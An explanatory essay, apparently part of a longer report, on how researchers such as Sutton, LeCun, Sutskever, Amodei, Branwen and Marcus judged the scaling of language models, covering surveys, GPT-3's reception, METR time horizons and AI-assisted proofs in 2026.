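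The quarter is an informal judgement, but the objection describes pretraining well. Developers have in effect accepted part of it, since they now train models with rewards, which give a model a goal, and use compilers or proof checkers to provide feedback that no author wrote in advance. Reinforcement learning, Sutton's own field, also gives a reason to doubt the other part of his view. Without pretraining, a network would almost never write a correct proof, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from.

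His point about continual learning is harder to answer. A deployed model can read its notes and learn from what happens during a task, as the best systems did in the ARC-AGI games, but its weights usually stay the same until its developer trains it again.

### Long tasks and mathematics in 2026

METR measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models of March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

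LeCun's formula allows a rough estimate. If the risk of failure is constant, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of work, and a model with a 27-hour horizon has a 2.5% chance. The second model would complete tasks of nearly nine hours 80% of the time, but would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 23 minutes. Errors still compound, which matters to anyone who needs near-certainty, but the error rate has fallen enough that they no longer prevent models from completing long tasks.

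The exact horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them to allow for uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those estimates could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own research work. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real projects have less clear goals than test tasks, and their results are harder to check, so the METR figures are best read as what models can do on well-defined tasks.

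Mathematics is the clearest case of a well-defined task, and LeCun included it in his 2024 list of things that language models are not good for. Results in 2026 overturned that judgement. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to its November report *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. People had already proved that theorem, but AI systems have also settled open problems. *The Quantum Insider* reported in November that a system running an unreleased Anthropic model had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run.

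These systems do much more than continue a text. Their models are trained extensively with reinforcement learning after pretraining, and they write very long chains of thought. Many copies can work on parts of a problem, keep notes in files and run programs. Mathematicians and engineers choose the problems and sometimes guide the search. The proof checker Lean deals most directly with compounding errors. It rejects any invalid step, so a model can fail thousands of times and still finish with a correct proof.

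The models at the centre of these systems still begin with pretraining on next-token prediction and still produce text one token at a time, although LeCun could call all these changes the major redesign he said was needed. Most of what developers added lets the model detect errors and try again.

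## What researchers expected and where they put their effort

In October 2012, a few weeks after a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, Karpathy (2012), then a graduate student, published *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, a blog post about a funny photograph. In the photograph, a man weighs himself while Barack Obama secretly presses a foot on the scale and the people behind them laugh. To get the joke, Karpathy explained, a computer would have to know that some of the people are reflections in mirrors, that a scale measures force, that the man can't see the foot, that people worry about their weight, and that the onlookers know he is about to be confused. "We are very, very far and this depresses me," he wrote. He had heard the suggestion that more images, video and perhaps text, with a better training objective, would be enough, but he didn't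 believe it and thought that machines might need bodies and years of experience.

In March 2023 Karpathy, by then at OpenAI, reported that GPT-4 had explained the photograph, though he worried that his own post might have been in the model's training text. He is still more cautious than many of his colleagues. In *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), he put general AI about a decade away and described the estimate as intuition from some 15 years of watching other people's predictions.

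When someone posted Karpathy's 2015 text-generating networks on an online forum and commented that strong AI might be near, most people who replied disagreed. One person cited Karpathy's own post from 2012. Another pointed out that Karpathy had underestimated progress before. He had expected programs to struggle to get past 80% accuracy on a set of small labelled pictures, with 85% to 90% perhaps possible, and four years later they reached 95%. A third objected that the code the network generated only looked like code. Someone answered that the network had seen only C code and never a running program, and that a person who had never programmed might not learn much more from the same text. To get better results, people suggested using parse trees or genetic algorithms rather than training a larger network.

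### LeCun's cake

LeCun came closer to describing how developers would later train their models. In a 2016 talk, quoted in Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), he said that if intelligence is a cake, "the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning", meaning learning from unlabelled data. Learning from labelled examples was the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. He reasoned that these kinds of training provide very different amounts of information. A reward supplies a few bits now and then, and a label perhaps 10 to 10,000 bits, but a learner that predicts the next frames of a video can check its predictions against millions of bits.

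Pretraining, fine-tuning and training by reward now come in that order, although training by reward, the cherry in LeCun's cake analogy, has become a much larger part of the process. In the abstract of his NeurIPS talk, *Predictive Learning*, LeCun mentions images, videos and text together and expects common sense to come from observing the world and acting in it, so he wasn't forecasting GPT-3. He says the main technical difficulty is that the world is only partly predictable. A model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but a video has too many possible next frames for that, so LeCun looked for another method and is still working on it.

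### Sutskever's slogan and Amodei's memo

Sutskever made the boldest early claim when he presented a neural translator at a conference in December 2014. He concluded that with a very big dataset and a very big neural network, "success is guaranteed". *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?* includes a partial transcript of him showing the old slides again ten years later.

In *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, a blog post from January 2015, Sutskever reasoned that a human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so whatever a person does in a tenth of a second takes no more than about ten steps in a row. If artificial neurons are roughly as capable as real ones, some ten-layer network can do the same thing. Sutskever called this a plausible hypothesis, not a fact. The argument covers recognising a face or a spoken word, but not writing an essay.

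Someone still has to find the right weights, and Sutskever estimated how many examples that takes. A network with N weights of 32 bits each can be set in at most 2^(32N) ways. By a theorem that Leslie Valiant published in 1984, a network's errors on its training examples and on new ones will be close once the number of examples exceeds the logarithm of this count by a small constant factor:

log₂(2^(32N)) = 32N

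By this rule, a network with 10 million weights needs about 320 million labelled examples, or 40 million if only 4 bits of each weight matter. As of 8 January 2015, Sutskever found learning without labels "completely mysterious and incomprehensible". In a podcast that year, transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, he called learning from labelled examples by far the most successful part of machine learning. People who now quote the slogan as an early forecast of pretraining on raw text therefore give him too much credit.

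They give him only a little too much credit, though. His recipe also applies to raw text, which supplies its own labels. He also pointed out on one of the 2014 slides that a model that predicts the next token well enough has captured the right distribution over whole sequences. Two years later he was working on the network that learned to track sentiment from Amazon reviews.

Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, wrote an internal memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it in 2026 when Patel asked him why scaling works (*Dario Amodei*). In the memo, he argued that clever new methods matter little and listed seven things that do: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical factors that keep the numbers in the network stable. The memo was about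 games and robots as much as language.

Amodei dated the memo to 2017 but also said that GPT-1 had just come out, which happened in June 2018. Speaking to the Council on Foreign Relations, he said his group recognized scaling in 2019 and 2020. These discrepancies are small, but they are a reason not to treat his recollection as a dated forecast. He was more specific about what persuaded him. GPT-1 had trained on a narrow collection of fiction, and improvements there didn't carry over well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 trained on web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and it did much better on other kinds of text. When he gave a model a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern by doing a rough linear regression, which nobody had taught it to do.

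Even so, Amodei recalls giving the idea only about a 50% chance in 2019. In 2026 he gave a 90% chance that AI would reach what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years.

Sutskever had become less enthusiastic about pretraining. In December 2024 he said, "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," arguing that there is only one internet to train on (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development*, 2024). Amodei told Patel in 2026 that pretraining was still producing gains.

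### "The Bitter Lesson" and a better one

In March 2019 Sutton published a short essay, "The Bitter Lesson", which believers in scaling have quoted ever since. He argued from 70 years of AI research that when researchers build their own knowledge into a program, it is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off and someone overtakes them with a general method and more computing power. His examples were chess, where the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, as well as Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as two kinds of method that keep improving with more computing power.

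"The Bitter Lesson" doesn't propose training on text, and Sutton has since argued that text prediction leaves out most of intelligence. A reader can accept the essay's lesson and still think OpenAI scaled up the wrong thing.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed the AI laboratory at MIT, replied within a week in "A Better Lesson". He argued that the successes Sutton cited relied heavily on human ingenuity. People had labelled the training images and designed convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, to recognise an object wherever it appeared in the picture. Brooks said the networks still made mistakes that no child makes, such as reading a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it as a speed limit sign. He also objected that the approach depended on computing power getting cheaper when Moore's law was slowing down, and he contrasted its energy use with that of a brain,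 which runs on about 20 watts.

Brooks was right about the networks of 2019. His point about design weakened a year later, when Google researchers showed that a transformer with very little built-in knowledge of images could match the best convolutional networks if it trained on hundreds of millions of pictures. He was also right about cost, but companies responded by spending more.

### What the laboratories worked on

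OpenAI didn't start with text either. Its largest project in 2018 was a system that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. In an interview quoted in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba recalled that people expected existing reinforcement learning to have no chance at the game. They were surprised that "methods that already exist, with appropriate scale work extremely well". GPT-2 and GPT-3 applied the same approach of scaling up existing methods to language.

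This cost more than a charity could raise, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investment, and Microsoft put in a billion dollars. Branwen describes OpenAI's approach as a bet that made sense for an outsider. OpenAI had neither DeepMind's staff nor Google's money, so it could not win by DeepMind's methods and had little to lose by trying something else.

DeepMind's published work shows that it had put most of its effort into reinforcement learning and ideas from neuroscience. According to Branwen, its leaders believed in a "weak scaling hypothesis", in which general intelligence would need the right algorithms for each part of a mammal's brain, invented one at a time, and only then a lot of computing power. He says they expected this to take another decade or two, and were relaxed about competitors because they had Google's money and a head start. He thought Google Brain, Google's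 other AI laboratory, was too focused on products and would build very large models mainly for things like Google Translate.

These claims about motives rest on Branwen alone, an outsider reading papers and interviews. They fit what the two laboratories had published by mid-2020, but Google had enlarged language models too. Its T5 had 11 billion weights, seven times as many as GPT-2. Its best-known language model, BERT, was trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, which is useful for understanding a search query but not for writing. Google began using BERT in its search engine in 2019, so its choices look more like an effort to improve search than a lack of vision.

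Branwen also expected competitors to be too attached to their existing approaches to follow OpenAI in time. But DeepMind changed course within months of GPT-3, at about the time Branwen was complaining that nobody had. DeepMind's documentation for Gopher, a larger model than GPT-3, dates it to December 2020, though the company published nothing about it for another year.

Few university groups could spend 5 million dollars on one training run, and students learn little from an idea they can't afford to test. Norvig remembers hearing Geoffrey Hinton talk about neural networks at Berkeley in about 1981, then going back to the laboratory with other students to build one. On their first real problem, the network ran overnight and for another day without converging, so they returned to their usual methods. Branwen calculates that a 2020 graphics processor would have done the same computing in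 under a millisecond.

Even people with access to large computers could draw the wrong conclusion. In 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gray noted that, by Turing's estimate, supercomputers should have been close to human intelligence, that they plainly weren't, and that "we are missing something very fundamental". Branwen answers that nobody had tried, because their owners wanted supercomputers for physics and would not have given them up for years of tinkering with neural networks.

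Publication habits also rewarded new components over larger models. A paper needs something new, and a new component that raised a score counted, whereas making the same model a hundred times larger looked like engineering. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen describes rereading papers from the 2010s that combined a dozen components for a small improvement and had no influence afterwards. He had been keen on one such line of work, the automated search for better network designs, but decided that most of it had wasted computing power that would have been better used to enlarge a standard model. Some academics had good reasons to resist scaling. *Green AI* (2019), by Roy Schwartz and colleagues, proposed judging papers on efficiency as well as accuracy, partly to reduce energy use and partly so that people with small budgets could still take part.

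### What surveys found

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers in 2012 and 2013 which approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They approached 549 people in four groups and got 170 answers. The groups were the participants of two sets of conferences, one on the philosophy of AI and one on general intelligence, the members of a Greek AI society, and the 100 most cited AI authors. People could choose as many approaches as they liked from a list:

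| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42% |
| Artificial neural networks | 40% |
| Faster hardware | 37% |
| Large datasets | 36% |
| Methods nobody knows yet | 33% |
| Logic-based systems | 21% |

Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets were the combination that worked, and more than a third of respondents chose each of them. That is more support than the story that everyone doubted them would suggest. But two of the four groups surveyed came from conferences on unusual subjects, and only 29 of the 100 most cited authors replied. The survey also didn't list text prediction as an option, so we can't learn from it what respondents thought of that approach.

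In 2022, Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues asked language researchers much more directly whether existing techniques, scaled up with whatever computing power and data might exist this century, would practically solve any important problem in language processing. Their main sample was 327 people who had published at least two papers at the leading language-research venues in the previous three years, roughly 5% of those who qualified. Only 17% agreed, but respondents guessed on average that 47% of their colleagues would.

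In the month the survey began, Branwen wrote that most researchers still had no interest in scaling, yet many had come to see themselves as a powerless minority overrun by its supporters. The survey confirms both claims. However, 57% of respondents agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards general intelligence, so the survey doesn't show that the field dismissed them. The question about scaling was also very demanding, because it covered every important problem and ruled out new techniques.

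In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, published a survey with 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics. 76% said that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. This doesn't show that opinion had changed since 2022, because the questions and the people differed. It is also unclear what respondents counted as a current approach. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only months before, so some may have had training by reward in mind and others only larger pretraining runs.

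### The reception of GPT-3

When OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, it seemed to Branwen to have "sunk almost without a trace". He recalls scoffing at the waste of training a model over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 for moderately better scores. His impression is that the title of a blog post from that week, "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper", summed up the consensus.

The benchmark scores explain the disappointment. On SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with a few examples in its input. BERT, with about a five-hundredth as many weights, had scored 69.0 after fine-tuning, and the best fine-tuned system 89.0. By this measure, an enormous model was barely better than a small one from 2018. The interesting part, which the scores did not reflect, was that GPT-3 had not been trained on any of these tasks.

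Opinion changed over the summer, when OpenAI let outsiders try GPT-3. In July a headline in *MIT Technology Review* called it "shockingly good" and "completely mindless". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the hype was "way too much". In August Marcus and Ernest Davis published a list of its mistakes. Given a story about a thirsty person who had added a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and was "now dead".

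Such examples showed that GPT-3 was unreliable. They were weaker evidence about what it had learned, because a model that continues a story may write a poisoning scene whatever it has learned about juice. Branwen's rule is that sampling can show that a model has some piece of knowledge but not that it lacks it. This is a fair warning, but people can also use it to excuse any failure. In December the NeurIPS conference gave the GPT-3 paper one of its three best paper awards, and by then, according to Branwen, researchers were saying they had expected its results all along.

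### Forecasts and hindsight

Branwen's sharpest criticism is that the experts who dismissed scaling had no model of how AI progresses and made no testable predictions. He challenged anyone who still saw almost no chance of general AI in the next few decades to say whether they had made a written prediction of GPT-3's abilities, and which specific task or number would change their mind.

Researchers in the field made testable predictions, although op-ed writers often did not. The sceptics produced most of the tests that later models had to pass, including the Winograd schemas, SCAN and ARC, and they stated in advance that existing methods would do badly. Ordinary researchers also forecast when AI would reach particular milestones. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. The median forecast for AI writing a good high-school essay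 was 2026, about four years too late. The median forecast for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a famously hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, was around 2050, more than two decades too late.

The believers also predicted less than it seems in hindsight. Kaplan and colleagues forecast GPT-3's loss closely, but nobody forecast its abilities, as Branwen admits. He credits Moravec, Legg, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sutskever and Amodei with having foreseen how the decade would go. They all believed in neural networks or in computing power, but none of them is on record before 2018 as expecting general intelligence to come from next-token prediction in particular. Legg helped found the laboratory that, by Branwen's account, was pursuing a different plan.

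People also forget the expectations that weren't met. In the blog post where Sutskever found unsupervised learning mysterious, he called the Neural Turing Machine "a very important step", but hardly anyone builds one now. He also wrote that people in the 1980s had believed neural networks could solve everything. They were as convinced as he was, but had to wait 25 years for fast enough computers.

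Branwen has since reviewed his own forecasts. In 2022 he expected the large technology companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT came out six months later, and he now calls this his most important wrong prediction. He expected the largest vision models to stop falling for images designed to fool them, and notes that this remains unproven. He also predicted no major progress in self-driving cars within two years, but in that time Waymo grew to more than 50,000 paid rides a week. He was right about dense models and about video generation being the next thing to work.

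Forecasters can be scored like language models, by how surprised they were by the outcome. Someone who gave scaling a 50% chance of working, as Amodei remembers doing, was surprised by 1 bit, compared with 4.3 bits for someone who gave it 5%. That is a real difference in Amodei's favour, but it rests on one event and a probability he recalled later. If 40 researchers each back a different long shot with a 5% chance, on average two will be right and will seem to have had unusual foresight.

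The believers' best defence is that they did more than guess. OpenAI trained a series of models, measured the trend, and spent more as the trend held. This is better evidence of judgement than a quotation from 2014. If the sceptics had had the money, they could have used the same method to try to prove the believers wrong.

### What the sceptics say now

LeCun still holds in 2026 that training on text alone is not enough. In 2016 he listed text alongside images and video as raw material for learning about the world, but he has since come to see it as a very poor source. This view led him to predict in a January 2022 podcast that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because, he said, no text contains this fact. Chatbots were giving the right answer within little more than a year. In January 2025 he predicted that something else would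 replace the current kind of language model within three to five years. That period has not yet ended, although language models remain at the centre of the leading systems.

LeCun's best remaining argument is about physical skills. The best reply is that developers stopped training on text alone years ago. He could call this a concession, and it partly is one, but the models that also learn from images and rewards are still built around the next-token prediction he called doomed.

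Chollet has changed his mind more. In June 2024 he told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years, by drawing money and attention to language models and making leading laboratories stop publishing. Six months later he called the o3 preview's results on his own test a genuine breakthrough, and said it could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models could not. He didn't think it was general intelligence, and he still judges systems by how efficiently they learn. Descendants of those language models have since reached near-perfect scores on three generations of his tests, which is hard to reconcile with a setback of five to ten years, though nobody knows what researchers would have found if the same money had gone to a different idea.

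Marcus has wanted hybrids of neural networks and explicit symbols since the 1990s, and in 2025 he argued that the industry had quietly built them. Models such as o3 write and run computer code while they work on a problem, and code is a system of symbols. He is partly right, because the strongest mathematical results depend on a proof checker that contains no neural network. But he had expected that people would have to build the symbolic part into the machine's reasoning, whereas in these systems a network first trained to predict the next token writes the symbols and controls when to use them.

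Marcus has also answered Branwen's challenge. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds the bet is worth taking for Marcus if he sees more than a 9% chance that AI will fall short, so accepting it requires less confidence than his essays express. One of the tasks is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check, which AI agents have now done for Fermat's Last Theorem. Other tasks include writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and a screenplay worthy of an Oscar.
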